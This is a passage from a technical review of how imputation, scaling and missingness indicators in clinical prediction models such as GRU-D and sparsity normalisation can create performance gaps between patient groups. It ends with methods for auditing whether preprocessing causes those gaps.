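| Fill with the observed mean, then calculate statistics | 4.47 | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill with 0, then calculate statistics | 3.93 | 2.00 | −0.44 | −1.33 |

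If each hospital scaled its own data this way, a model trained at the hospital that tests 80% of its patients would give too much weight to abnormal results from the other hospital. The same can happen within one hospital if a developer fills in missing values and then scales each patient group separately. If 60% of one group and 80% of another were tested, and the tested patients' results had the same spread in both groups, the same deviation from the group's mean would produce a z-score 15% larger in the less tested group.

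The shrinkage can also destroy information. Some pipelines limit z-scores to the range from −3 to 3 so that recording errors do not disrupt training. For a test recorded in 20% of patients, the upper limit would lie only 1.34 true standard deviations above the mean. If the results followed a bell curve, about 9% of tested patients would exceed it, compared with 0.1% if the developer had used the standard deviation of the recorded values. The model would receive the same value for all of these patients, who would be the most ill for a test like lactate.

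Researchers often calculate the statistics after imputation. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) did this in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, a MIMIC-III benchmark whose pipeline several other teams have used. They carried the last value forward, or used a fixed normal value if there was none, and then calculated each variable's mean and standard deviation. *Artificial neural networks condensation* (2018) describes the same order. Because the imputed values are not the column's mean, the standard deviation does not shrink by exactly √*p*, and imputing a normal value far from the recorded mean can increase it.

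Imputing before normalising has one advantage when measurements are repeated. Suppose clinicians measure one patient's lactate 12 times in a day and always find 5.0, and measure another's twice and find 1.0 both times. The mean of the recorded values is 4.43 because the sicker patient supplied most of them. Carrying values forward to every hour weights both patients equally and gives a mean of about 3.0. A developer can get the same result without imputation by averaging each patient's readings before averaging across patients.

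Research on proteins gives another reason to scale first. *Normalization and missing value imputation for label-free LC-MS analysis* concerns mass spectrometry, where some samples read systematically higher than others and normalisation is meant to remove the difference. Imputed values can hide that difference, and they are themselves distorted if they are estimated from distorted measurements. In clinical data, two laboratories' analysers might give different lactate readings for the same blood. The developer should correct for that before an imputation method is fitted to data from both.

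### The variable sparsity problem

An input of zero adds nothing to a network's weighted sums, so filling gaps with zero can make the output depend on how many tests a patient had. Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, call this the variable sparsity problem. In the simplest case they analyse, a network with *L* layers and neither constants nor non-linear steps, the expected output is

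E[output] = (∏ *n*ᵢ₋₁ *μ*ᵢ) · *μ*ₓ · *μ*ₘ.

Here *n*ᵢ₋₁ is the number of inputs to layer *i*, *μ*ᵢ is that layer's mean weight, *μ*ₓ is the mean of the true input values, and *μ*ₘ is the share of inputs observed. If the share observed halves, so does the expected output.

The proof assumes that values are missing completely at random (MCAR), that all inputs have the same mean, and that the weights are independent of one another and of the inputs. Training breaks the independence assumption because it fits the weights to the data. For networks with the usual non-linear steps, Yi and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the expected output depends on the share of values observed.

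They also looked for the effect in a trained network by deleting different numbers of values at random from the record of a random test patient in PhysioNet 2012. The predicted risk of death rose with the number of values left in the record, although deaths in the dataset showed no such trend.

Their correction, sparsity normalisation, multiplies each patient's inputs by *K*/*k*, where *k* is the number of values the patient has and *K* is the average number in the training data. If *K* is 8, the method doubles the values of a patient with 4 tests and halves those of a patient with 16. This in effect assumes that the missing tests would have resembled the recorded ones. That is reasonable under MCAR, but if clinicians ordered only the 4 tests they expected to be abnormal, doubling the results would exaggerate the patient's illness.

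Yi and colleagues tested the correction on Korean national health insurance records of about 300,000 people, using a small network to predict five diseases from 34 examinations. The table shows the average AUC over five runs.

| Disease | Zero filling | Zero filling with correction | Zero filling with batch normalisation | Mean imputation | MICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.708 |
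| Fatty liver | 0.675 | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.677 | 0.690 |
| Hypertension | 0.798 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.791 | 0.796 |
| Heart failure | 0.783 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.922 |

The correction gave the highest AUC for every disease, but its benefit was much smaller in networks that used dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. For diabetes, the improvement over zero filling fell from 0.016 to 0.004.

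The mean imputation results also raise doubts about the explanation. Under MCAR, filling gaps with the mean keeps the average input the same however many values are missing, so it should remove the problem the formula describes. Yet mean imputation did no better than zero filling for most diseases. The correction may have helped partly for another reason, such as making training more stable.

Batch normalisation did slightly worse than plain zero filling for all five diseases. It rescales the values inside a network by subtracting the mean of the current batch of training patients and dividing by their standard deviation. It applies the same formula to every patient in the batch, so a unit whose value rises with the number of tests still does so afterwards. Layer normalisation rescales each patient's values separately. In a film recommendation model, Yi and colleagues found that neither technique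 removed the dependence on the number of known values, except with weights restrained so strongly that the predictions became almost constant. Batch normalisation could also disadvantage a minority, since the batch mean mostly reflects the majority.

*In Defense of Zero Imputation for Tabular Deep Learning* (Van Ness and Udell, 2023) found that, on real-world data, ordinary networks with zero filling predicted as well as more powerful networks that learn to impute and predict together. This is compatible with the Korean results, where zero filling performed about as well as mean imputation and only slightly worse than MICE.

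The best constant for filling gaps may depend on the type of model. *Investigating the Impact of Missing Value Handling* (Larionov et al., 2025) compared neural networks with boosted decision trees on insurance claims data in which missingness was informative. A carefully tuned simple network matched the trees under some methods of handling missing values, but the trees did substantially better when gaps were filled with a value below the column's minimum. A tree can separate such a value from the real measurements with a single split, whereas a network receives it as an extreme input.

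### Groups whose average differs from the pooled mean

Min-max scaling made every recorded value in the Korean data zero or higher, so a missing value lowered the average input. For PhysioNet 2012, Yi and colleagues used z-scores, which make *μ*ₓ zero. The expected output in their formula is then zero, whatever share of the values is observed. Consistent with this, the correction did not improve the AUC for death in hospital, which was 0.818 without it and 0.815 with it.

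Centring does not protect every group, as a short extension of the argument shows. Let a score be the weighted sum of a patient's z-scores, with missing ones set to zero. For group *g* and test *j*, let *α* be the observation rate and *δ* the average z-score of the group's recorded results. The group's average score is

E[score | *g*] = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *α*_gj *δ*_gj.

Every *δ* is zero for the whole population by construction, so the population's average score is zero whatever the observation rates. If a group's recorded mean differs from the pooled mean, its *δ* is not zero, and its average score depends on how often clinicians test its members. If gaps occur at random within the group, less frequent testing moves its average score towards zero, the population average.

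Suppose ten tests each have a weight of 0.2 and a group averages half a standard deviation above the pooled mean on all of them. Its average score is 1.0 with complete records, 0.8 with 80% of values recorded and 0.5 with 50%. If a score of zero corresponds to log-odds of −2, the predicted risks at these averages are 27%, 23% and 18%. The model would therefore underestimate the risk of a group that is sicker than average and seldom tested.

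The error can go the other way. If the group's values were higher for a harmless reason, such as more muscle producing more creatinine, the complete records would overstate its risk and the missing values would partly hide the error. A deep network can also learn non-linear rules that change the size of the shift, so the formula describes a tendency and does not predict the shift in a particular model.

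A shift in a whole group's scores can change its false negative rate without changing the AUC within the group (see the first section). According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), the false positive rate at a shared threshold also changes.

### Choosing the reference population

Using a different reference for each group can still hide signs of illness, because every choice of reference removes some differences between patients.

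| Patients who supply the mean and standard deviation | What the z-score preserves | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All training patients (pooled) | Differences between patients, groups and hospitals | Only the units of measurement |
| The patient's group | The patient's position within the group | Differences between group averages |
| The patient's hospital | The patient's position within the hospital | Differences in equipment and in how ill each hospital's patients are |
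| The patient alone, at earlier times | Changes from the patient's usual level | The usual level itself |

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, can be normalised against a pooled or a sex-specific reference, and the choice changes how abnormal a result looks. Suppose men average 150 g/L and women 135 g/L, with a standard deviation of 10 in each sex and equal numbers of both. A result of 130 then has a pooled z-score of −1 for either sex, but a sex-specific z-score of −2 for a man and −0.5 for a woman. The sex-specific score is better at showing that something may be wrong with the man, but the pooled score is more useful if the outcome depends on how much oxygen the blood can carry.

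Group-specific scaling does more harm when the averages differ because one group is sicker. For example, patients with poor access to care may arrive late and average a lactate of 3.0, while others average 2.0. If the standard deviation is 1.0 in both groups, a lactate of 3.0 becomes 0 for the late arrivals and +1 for everyone else, so the model would treat the late arrivals' typical illness as normal.

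Missing data can also distort the mean and standard deviation used to normalise a group's values. In the earlier worked example, the five tested minority patients had a mean lactate of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so a lactate of 4.0 has a z-score of 0.5. If clinicians had tested all ten, the mean would have been 2.5, the standard deviation 1.5 and the z-score 1.0. Selective testing therefore halves the z-score of the sickest patients, even though their values were measured rather than imputed.

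Per-hospital scaling can correct for an analyser that reads too high, but it also makes the average patient at a specialist centre look like the average patient at a small local hospital. Each hospital also needs enough data to calculate its own statistics, and the √*p* problem returns if it fills gaps before scaling. Azam and Singh's work suggests that differences between hospitals can be large. Their model for predicting systolic blood pressure explained 25% of the variance in MIMIC-III patients but did slightly worse in eICU than predicting the average for everyone.

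Azam and Singh report that measurement frequency differed most between the two databases, followed by urea nitrogen and heart rate. That ranking is uncertain because the distance they use appears to depend on each variable's units. They did not test separate scaling for each hospital, so their results cannot show whether it would have helped.

Scaling a patient's values by the patient's own history makes a sudden change easy to detect but hides a chronic abnormality. Someone whose creatinine is always 4.0 mg/dL, which indicates serious kidney disease, would look the same as someone whose creatinine is always 1.0. The method also depends heavily on how often clinicians test. With a single reading, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. With two different readings, the z-scores are always −1 and +1, whether lactate rose from 1.0 to 1.1 or from 1.0 to 9.0.

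A compromise is to combine the patient's history with population data, as *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026) recommends for interpreting laboratory results. A simple version estimates the patient's usual level as

(*k* × own mean + *λ* × population mean) / (*k* + *λ*),

where *k* is the number of earlier readings and *λ* is the variance within patients divided by the variance between them. If the two variances are equal, the patient's own mean has a weight of 50% after one reading and 80% after four. This avoids the worst errors from short histories, but patients in seldom-tested groups are still judged mainly against other people.

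For most models, a pooled reference calculated from recorded training values is the safest starting point. It keeps the differences between groups, so the network can use them if they matter. A developer who chooses another reference should have a medical or technical reason to think the differences it removes are irrelevant to the outcome.

### Brain scans and a mostly white reference

*To which reference class do you belong?* (Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) examines how the reference population affects racial groups in normative models, which estimate the healthy range of a brain measurement. Like a z-score, the deviation score for a brain region measures how far a person is from the expected value. The training samples were mostly white (93% in one and 99.6% in another).

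The researchers compared the average deviation scores of Asian, Black and white people in each brain region, and counted how many people in each group had scores beyond ±2. They tested the group differences statistically, correcting for the large number of regions. They also trained a logistic regression to predict self-reported race from the deviation scores. If the reference had suited all groups equally well and the groups' brains had been equally healthy, the scores should have contained little information about race.

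They found racial disparities in all of these analyses. Adding race to the normative model did not reliably remove the disparities, and they concluded that existing data and common modelling techniques could not easily solve the problem. One likely reason is that the data included few people who were not white. A sample of 10,000 that is 99.6% white would have only 40 people from whom to estimate how every other group differs.

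If a healthy group averages only half a standard deviation below the reference, with the same spread, 7.3% of its members will have scores beyond ±2, compared with 4.6% of the reference population. A clinician might mistake these extra extreme scores for signs of disease. The study did not measure the effect on a diagnostic model. Some group differences in brain structure could also reflect real differences in health or living conditions. Adjusting for race would hide those differences, just as group-specific scaling hides a group's higher lactate.

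### Direct tests are scarce

Few studies have directly tested how the choice of scaling changes a model's performance for different groups, and the closest ones do not use clinical data. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, examined 37 machine learning pipelines for tasks such as predicting credit risk and reoffending. They removed one preprocessing step at a time and counted how many predictions in each group changed for better or worse. Their comparison included z-scores and min-max scaling. They found that some preprocessing steps make models unfair. In one credit pipeline, selecting the most informative columns changed the prediction from good to bad credit for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women.

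*FairPrep* (2019) compared scaled and unscaled inputs over 216 runs on a dataset of 118 people. Without scaling, a model could fail to learn anything useful, but decision trees were unaffected because they depend only on the order of the values in each column. The experiment mainly shows that scaling can affect overall performance. Its test sets of about 24 people were too small to compare racial groups precisely.

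*Beyond Random Missingness* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest clinical test. It compared 11 imputation methods on PhysioNet 2012 data, normalising the data either before or after hiding values at random. The order made almost no difference to most imputation errors. SAITS, for example, had a mean absolute error of 0.267 either way when the researchers hid only recorded values.

With mean, median or last-value imputation, the AUC for death in hospital changed by up to 0.05 depending on the order. That is surprisingly large, because hiding values at random should barely change a column's mean or standard deviation. Differences between training runs may explain part of it. Qian and colleagues did not compare patient groups, and random hiding would be unlikely to reveal a disparity because it removes values from every group at the same rate.

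## Giving the model the pattern of missingness

Imputation hides the gaps in a record by filling them. With information about where the gaps are, a model can treat a measured lactate of 3.0 differently from an imputed one. Some models receive the imputed values with a mask that marks which values were missing, while others skip imputation and use only the values that clinicians recorded. Both kinds of model can learn from clinicians' decisions about whom to test, including any inequality in those decisions.

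### Missing indicators

Missing indicators are the columns of the mask, supplied to the model as extra inputs. Each variable usually has one, which doubles the number of inputs. In the first section's invented table, patients 2, 3 and 5 share a lactate z-score of 0. With the indicator, the lactate inputs are (0, 1) for patient 3, who had the test, and (0, 0) for the other two.

Statisticians have used missingness indicators in regressions since the 1970s. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, were apparently the first to combine these indicators with recurrent networks, and they explain why networks gain more from them than regressions do. Suppose a regression's score includes the terms *w·x* + *θ*·(1 − *m*), where *m* is 1 if *x* was measured and 0 if it was not, and the developer fills missing values with 0. A missing value then adds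 *θ* to the score, as a measured value of *θ*/*w* would, so the regression in effect learns a single fill value and uses it for all untested patients. A network can use the other inputs to interpret missing values differently, learning for example that a missing heart rate means one patient has gone for a walk and another is having an emergency.

Lipton and colleagues tested this on 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The models received 13 variables and predicted which of 128 diagnoses each child had. The table shows the AUC averaged over the diagnoses.

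| Inputs | Logistic regression | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps filled with zero | 0.724 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Gaps filled with zero, plus indicators | 0.727 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| Last value carried forward | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.806 |
| Last value carried forward, plus indicators | 0.744 | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| Indicators only | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.783 |

Adding missingness indicators barely changed the regression's performance but improved both networks. The recurrent network did better with the indicators alone than the regression did with the measurements. For end-stage kidney disease, the recurrent network's AUC was 0.904 with indicators alone and 0.855 with measurements alone, although the test set contained only about 25 children with the disease.

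The recurrent network also did better with zero filling than with values carried forward, even without indicators. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise the zeros as gaps. If so, a developer who leaves out the indicators cannot be sure that the model ignores missingness.

### Time since the last measurement

An indicator does not distinguish a patient whose last lactate test was an hour ago from one whose last test was yesterday. Che and colleagues therefore gave their recurrent network, GRU-D, a further input *δ*, the time since the last measurement of each variable. GRU-D uses *δ* to decide how far to trust the old value:

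*γ* = exp(−max(0, *wδ* + *b*))

*x̂* = *m·x* + (1 − *m*)·(*γ·x*_last + (1 − *γ*)·*x̄*)

Here *x*_last is the patient's last recorded value, *x̄* is the training mean, and *w* and *b* are numbers the network learns for each variable. A measured value passes through unchanged. The replacement for a missing value starts near the last reading, when *γ* is close to 1, and moves towards the mean as *γ* falls. For example, the last lactate might be 6.0 and the mean 3.0, with *w* at 0.1 per hour and *b* at 0. The model's input is then 5.5 after 2 hours, 4.1 after 10 hours and 3.3 after 24 hours.

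Keeping *γ* at 1 carries the last value forward, and setting it to 0 gives mean imputation. GRU-D learns a balance between the two for each variable while it learns to predict the outcome. In the PhysioNet 2012 data, the decay rate was nearly constant for most variables, but old readings of weight, blood acidity, temperature and breathing rate lost influence quickly. The network also shrinks its hidden state as time passes and takes the mask as a direct input.

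The table gives the AUC for predicting death.

| Model | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network, mean imputation | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Recurrent network, last value carried forward | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| Recurrent network, mean imputation plus mask and *δ* | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

Attaching the mask and *δ* as extra inputs helped on one dataset but not the other. Che and colleagues also deleted values from complete recordings of hand gestures, varying how strongly the gaps correlated with the type of gesture. When the correlation was weak, the network with the extra inputs did badly, presumably because they were mostly noise. GRU-D performed best at every level of correlation.

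The justification for the decay is that the body tends to return to a normal state. But *x̄* is the mean of the recorded values, many of which come from sick patients, so it may not be a healthy value. The decay can also disadvantage patients whom clinicians seldom test. If two patients both have a constant lactate of 6.0, but clinicians test one every 2 hours and the other every 24, the first patient's input never falls below 5.5 while the second's drops to 3.3. The network could use *δ* to correct for this if its training data included enough seriously ill patients who were rarely tested.

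### Models that use only recorded values

A transformer can process a record as a list of measurements, each with its time and type, and the list can be any length. Nothing has to stand in for a test that nobody ordered. Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*, train such a model, AID-MAE, using two masks:

1. The intrinsic mask marks the values that clinicians never recorded.
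2. The augmented mask hides a random subset of the recorded values.
3. An encoder receives only the values that neither mask removes and turns them into a numerical summary of the patient.
4. A decoder uses the summary to estimate the recorded values, both hidden and visible. The loss ignores the values that clinicians never recorded.

The developer then trains the encoder further to predict an outcome. The first stage resembles the training of SAITS but is meant to produce a useful summary, not a completed table. Filling in the missing PhysioNet 2012 values with MICE before the first stage made the later predictions worse. Hiding rarely measured variables more often, which helps imputation, left the predictions about the same.

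AID-MAE had the highest AUC on all four tasks that Xiang and colleagues report, but the margins were small. For predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC-III, its AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.867 for XGBoost. On the other three tasks, it beat the best alternative by 0.002 to 0.005.

Without imputation, the pattern of missingness remains available to the model. The encoder receives exactly the tests that clinicians ordered, so the model can learn that patients with a lactate result tend to be sicker. Filtering and capping the data before training can also introduce bias. Xiang and colleagues discarded records with very few measurements or no laboratory results, which removed the least tested patients from both training and evaluation. They also capped each variable at its 5th and 95th percentiles, so the highest 5% of lactate results all became the same number.

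Many earlier models of this type shortened every record in a batch to the length of the shortest one. This discards most of the data on closely monitored patients. For example, a patient with hourly blood tests is left with no more data than one with a single morning sample. AID-MAE instead pads the shorter records and ignores the padding.

Written notes can be missing too. According to *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025), 24.5% of patients in MIMIC-IV have no discharge summary. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) built a model for sepsis patients that learns from both the timing and the content of notes. The model extends GRU-D with counts of how often clinicians measured each variable. A second component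 tracks whether notes exist, how recent they are and how fast they accumulate, without using their text. The model then weights the text according to these measurements.

For patients still alive after 72 hours in MIMIC-III, the model predicted later death in hospital with an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.844 for GRU-D. Most of the improvement came from adding notes. Without them, the model reached 0.857, so the measurement counts and other changes to the structured part account for at most 0.013 of the 0.042 gain.

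Liang and colleagues also used the model to recommend treatments. They estimated from past records that its recommendations would lead to better survival than clinicians' actual decisions, with the largest gain among the most severely ill, but no trial has tested this. They compared patients by severity, but the main results do not show whether the recommendations would be equally good for groups that receive less monitoring or have shorter notes.

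A developer can also train a model to rely less on missing values. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) does this for decision trees, tree ensembles and sparse linear models, but not for neural networks. For example, a tree might use lactate only in branches where most patients have a lactate result. But if the training penalty for relying on missing values counts all patients equally, the model could still rely on a test that is common in the majority and rare in a small group.

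### Comparing imputation with direct modelling

Bhandari and Tyagi (2026) compared the two approaches in a study that first appeared as the preprint *Mind the Gaps*. They tested four models on three datasets, including MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2012, after deleting 5% to 50% of the values under MCAR, MAR and MNAR rules. Models that handle missingness within their architecture generally lost less accuracy than an imputation-based baseline, especially when many values were missing. MNAR data were harder for every approach.

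They also used missForest, which estimates missing values with decision trees, to impute data before passing it to two of the direct models, Raindrop and CoFormer. This improved some measures slightly, but not consistently. The table shows the AUC on MIMIC-III with this step included.

| Model with missForest | MCAR, 5% deleted | MCAR, 50% deleted | MNAR, 5% deleted | MNAR, 50% deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
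| CoFormer | 0.739 | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.717 |
| Raindrop | 0.705 | 0.651 | 0.696 | 0.625 |

The choice of model mattered more here than the type of missingness. CoFormer's AUC under MNAR rose from 0.735 to 0.748 when the share of deleted values increased from 5% to 20%, so differences this small mean little. Imputation also changed the distribution of the variables, and the change grew with the number of filled values. In records that combined measurements with text, losing the notes usually reduced accuracy more than losing measurements.

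The results tables compare datasets, types of missingness and deletion rates, but not patient groups. The researchers also chose the rules for deleting values. The study therefore provides evidence about how models perform when more values are missing, but it cannot show whether direct modelling is fairer than imputation to patients who are seldom tested.

### Where indicators improve predictions

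Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) give the most detailed account of what indicators add, in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*. They trained recurrent networks on zero-filled data with and without indicators, using 8,000 records from the PhysioNet 2012 challenge and 40,336 from the 2019 challenge on predicting sepsis. For sepsis, they trained the networks on one hospital system's patients and tested them on another's. The table gives the AUC with its 95% confidence interval.

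| Prediction | Test patients | Without indicators | With indicators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | Same hospital system | 0.830 (0.81–0.85) | 0.842 (0.82–0.86) |
| Stay shorter or longer than 3 days | Same hospital system | 0.737 (0.71–0.77) | 0.814 (0.79–0.84) |
| Sepsis at any time during the stay | Different hospital system | 0.889 (0.88–0.90) | 0.907 (0.90–0.92) |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | Different hospital system | 0.766 (0.75–0.78) | 0.757 (0.74–0.77) |

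Indicators helped most with length of stay, which depends partly on how the hospital organises care. For bedside use, the contrast between the two sepsis tasks is more important. In the first, the network receives the whole record, including tests ordered after clinicians suspected sepsis, so the indicators may mostly reveal a diagnosis that clinicians had already made. The indicators did not help in the hourly task, where the network receives only the information available at the time. They led to earlier detection of some cases but also to more false alarms.

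The gain for sepsis at any time did carry over to a different hospital system. That is reassuring, but the evidence comes from only one pair of US hospital systems. The section on using models elsewhere covers what happens when testing habits differ.

The benefit also varied between groups. For length of stay, the AUC rose from 0.707 to 0.862 for patients aged 35 or younger, but only from 0.790 to 0.797 for those aged 55 to 65. The AUC for the youngest patients was therefore lower than the older group's without indicators and higher with them. There were only 268 patients in the youngest group, so the size of the change is uncertain. For predicting death, the change in AUC ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.6 depending on age, with wide confidence intervals. Indicators made almost no difference to predicting death among patients in coronary care.

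Singh and colleagues did not report results by race, insurance or sex. They left out sex because men and women had similar patterns of observed values. That is a weak reason, since men and women can be tested at the same rate and still differ in which patients get tested, as in the earlier example where untested women were about twice as likely to die as untested men.

### Clinical judgement and access to care

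Missingness indicators can improve predictions because clinicians may order tests in response to signs of illness that the data omit. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) illustrates this with 20,000 simulated patients. The outcome depended on two variables, one of which never appeared in the data. Clinicians were more likely to measure the other when both were high, so whether it was measured gave information about the unrecorded variable. A regression with an indicator and half of these measurements missing had an AUC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a regression with every measurement present.

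Doctors reading a chart also infer what a colleague suspected from the tests ordered. Lipton and colleagues therefore consider it neither practical nor always desirable to remove this information from a model.

However, a model given missingness indicators may learn who gets tested instead of who is ill. An invented example shows how one indicator can reflect both illness and access to care. A hospital has 900 majority patients and 100 minority patients, and 10% of each group die. In the majority, testing depends on expected illness, so clinicians test 90% of those who will die and 20% of the others. In the minority, testing depends on access to care, and 30% get the test whether or not they are ill. To keep the arithmetic simple, the indicator is the model's only input.

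| Patients | Number | Deaths | Actual risk | Predicted risk without indicator | Predicted risk with indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, tested | 243 | 81 | 33% | 10% | 31% |
| Majority, untested | 657 | 9 | 1.4% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Minority, tested | 30 | 3 | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| Minority, untested | 70 | 7 | 10% | 10% | 2.2% |

The indicator raises the overall AUC from 0.5 to about 0.82. It gives nearly correct risks for the majority, but in the minority it ranks patients no better than chance (AUC 0.5) and makes the predicted risks too high for some patients and too low for others. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the false negative rate is 10% in the majority and 70% in the minority. The model assigns a low risk to untested minority patients because untested majority patients are usually healthy.

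A model can safely use the same missingness indicator for every group only if being untested implies the same risk in each group, given the model's other inputs. That may be roughly true where testing follows expected illness in every group, but not where one group has poor access to care. This can explain why indicators helped under one scenario and harmed the minority group under another in simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues.

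A network that also receives the patient's group could learn a separate meaning for the indicator in each group, but in this example it would have to learn this from seven deaths. Vital signs could also help if they are abnormal in seriously ill patients who were not tested.

More care can also make patients look healthier than they are. Lipton and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients had done better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have treated them less aggressively, removing the reason for their lower risk.

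Using indicators can make them less reliable in a similar way. Groenwold gives the example of a general practice where doctors measure cholesterol only in patients they consider at risk, so a model learns that patients without a measurement have the best prognosis. Once doctors know that taking the measurement affects the predicted risk, they may order it for different patients, and a missing value no longer means what it did in the training data. In the simulation, the AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.541 when testing became random.

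Groenwold expects the problem to be greater for a printed score chart, where doctors can see every input, than for software that flags patients automatically. *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, an editorial by van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020), also covers transportability, a model's ability to perform in a new setting. Groenwold advises choosing a method according to how clinicians will decide on tests once the model is in use. For a group with limited access to care, that means asking whether its members will still go untested for reasons unrelated to their health.

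## Testing whether preprocessing has caused a gap between patient groups

Imputation or scaling can cause a gap between patient groups, but so can small group sizes, differences in how common the outcome is, or faulty labels. An auditor can test whether preprocessing is responsible by changing only the preprocessing and checking whether the gap changes.

### Comparing pipelines on the same patients

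The auditor uses the same training, validation and test patients and the same type of network throughout, but trains a separate model for each combination of imputation and scaling. Otherwise, a network trained on mean-filled data might be tested on MICE-filled data, and its errors would reflect the mismatch between the two.

Each version should also get the same number of tuning attempts, since settings tuned for one pipeline put the others at a disadvantage. Published code needs checking too, because Arif Khan and colleagues found data leakage and omitted tuning in existing implementations of imputation methods while building *Still More Shades of Null*.

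The auditor then compares AUC, FNR and calibration for each group. When comparing FNR, the auditor should set thresholds so that each version flags the same share of patients, such as 30% if the hospital can follow up 30%. A fixed cut-off, such as a predicted risk of 20%, may flag more patients under one imputation than another, and flagging more patients lowers the FNR by itself. Calibration can be summarised by dividing the number of deaths in a group by the sum of its predicted risks. The result is 1 if the predictions are right on average.

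Changing one step at a time shows which step matters. Suppose four versions give these gaps in FNR between women and men, in percentage points:

| Imputation | Scaling statistics from recorded values | Scaling statistics from the filled column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population mean | 11 | 12 |
| MICE | 4 | 5 |

Switching from population-mean imputation to MICE reduces the gap by 7 points under either scaling method, while switching the scaling method changes it by only 1 point. If the effect of imputation had depended on the scaling method, the auditor would have to report each combination separately.

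In the March 2025 revision of their study, Jeanselme and colleagues also propose one framework for choosing an imputation strategy based on measured performance and another for reporting the choice. Overall performance is not enough to guide that choice, because it would not have revealed that the gap for Black patients in MIMIC-III reversed.

If the gap is the same in every version, missing data may still be the cause, because all the versions lack the same values and imputation cannot restore information that nobody recorded. To estimate this loss, the auditor can select patients with nearly complete records, delete values at the rates found in the less-tested group, and compare the predictions before and after. This check is limited because patients with complete records tend to be sicker than others.

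### Removing values from one patient's record

The second test uses the trained model as it is. The auditor picks a test patient with many recorded values, deletes some at random, passes the record through the stored imputation and scaling, and notes the new predicted risk. The auditor repeats this a hundred times for each number of deletions, then calculates the average and spread of the predicted risks. Yi and colleagues used a test like this to demonstrate the variable sparsity problem.

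In an invented example, a model adds up contributions to a patient's log-odds of death, starting from −2. The patient's lactate contributes +1.2, creatinine +0.6, blood pressure +0.5, heart rate +0.3 and temperature −0.1, which brings the log-odds to 0.5 and the predicted risk to 62%. Mean imputation sets the contribution of a deleted value to zero. Deleting two of the five values therefore lowers the predicted risk to between 21% and 57%, depending on which two, with an average of 38%.

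The fall from 62% to 38% may be reasonable, because a prediction for a very sick patient should move towards the average when there is less information. The spread shows how much the prediction depends on which tests a clinician happened to order.

A fault is easier to recognise in a whole group than in a single patient. Random deletion is unrelated to patients' health, so a well-calibrated model's average predicted risk over many patients should stay the same however many values the auditor deletes. Suppose 12% of patients die in both the majority and a minority group, and the average predicted risk is 12% in both. If deleting half the values leaves the majority's average at 12% but lowers the minority's to 8%, the pipeline underestimates risk for minority patients with sparse records. One possible reason is that the minority group's average for a clinical measurement is far from the pooled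 mean, as described in the section on normalisation.

A model with missing indicators will often fail this test because the indicators mark a deleted value the same way as one a clinician chose not to measure. The failure shows how heavily the model relies on clinicians' testing habits, but its predictions for real records could still be accurate.

Real clinical data do not go missing randomly, so a more realistic version of the test copies real patterns of missing values. The auditor pairs a minority patient with a well-tested majority patient of similar age and diagnosis, then deletes from the majority patient's record every value that the minority patient lacked. Because nothing else in the record changes, a rise in the false negative rate (FNR) after many such swaps is caused by the minority patients' pattern of missing values. The test cannot reproduce the reasons why the minority patients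 went untested.

### Relating errors to the share of missing values

The third test asks whether patients with more gaps get worse predictions. For each test patient *i*, the auditor calculates the share of values missing, *k*, and the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The auditor plots one against the other and fits

errorᵢ = *a* + *b·k*ᵢ + *c·g*ᵢ + *d·k*ᵢ*·g*ᵢ,

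where *g* is 1 for patients in the group and 0 for everyone else. If *b* is positive, *c* and *d* are close to zero and the group has more missing values, the gap goes along with the amount of missing data. A positive *d* means that errors rise faster with missingness in the group than elsewhere, perhaps because the imputation fits its members badly. A positive *c* means the group has larger errors even with complete records, so filling in its members' own gaps cannot be the whole explanation.

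Squared error varies with a patient's risk, even when the model predicts that risk exactly. Its expected value for a patient with risk *p* is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at a risk of 10% and 0.25 at 50%. If clinicians test the sickest patients most, the best-documented patients may have the largest errors. The auditor should therefore also sort patients into fifths by *k* and compare AUC and calibration in each fifth.

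Similar performance across levels of missing data can also be misleading. Suppose one pipeline has an AUC of 0.90 for the patients with the fewest missing values and 0.75 for those with the most, while another has AUCs of 0.72 and 0.71. The second pipeline's performance varies less, but the first performs better in both groups.

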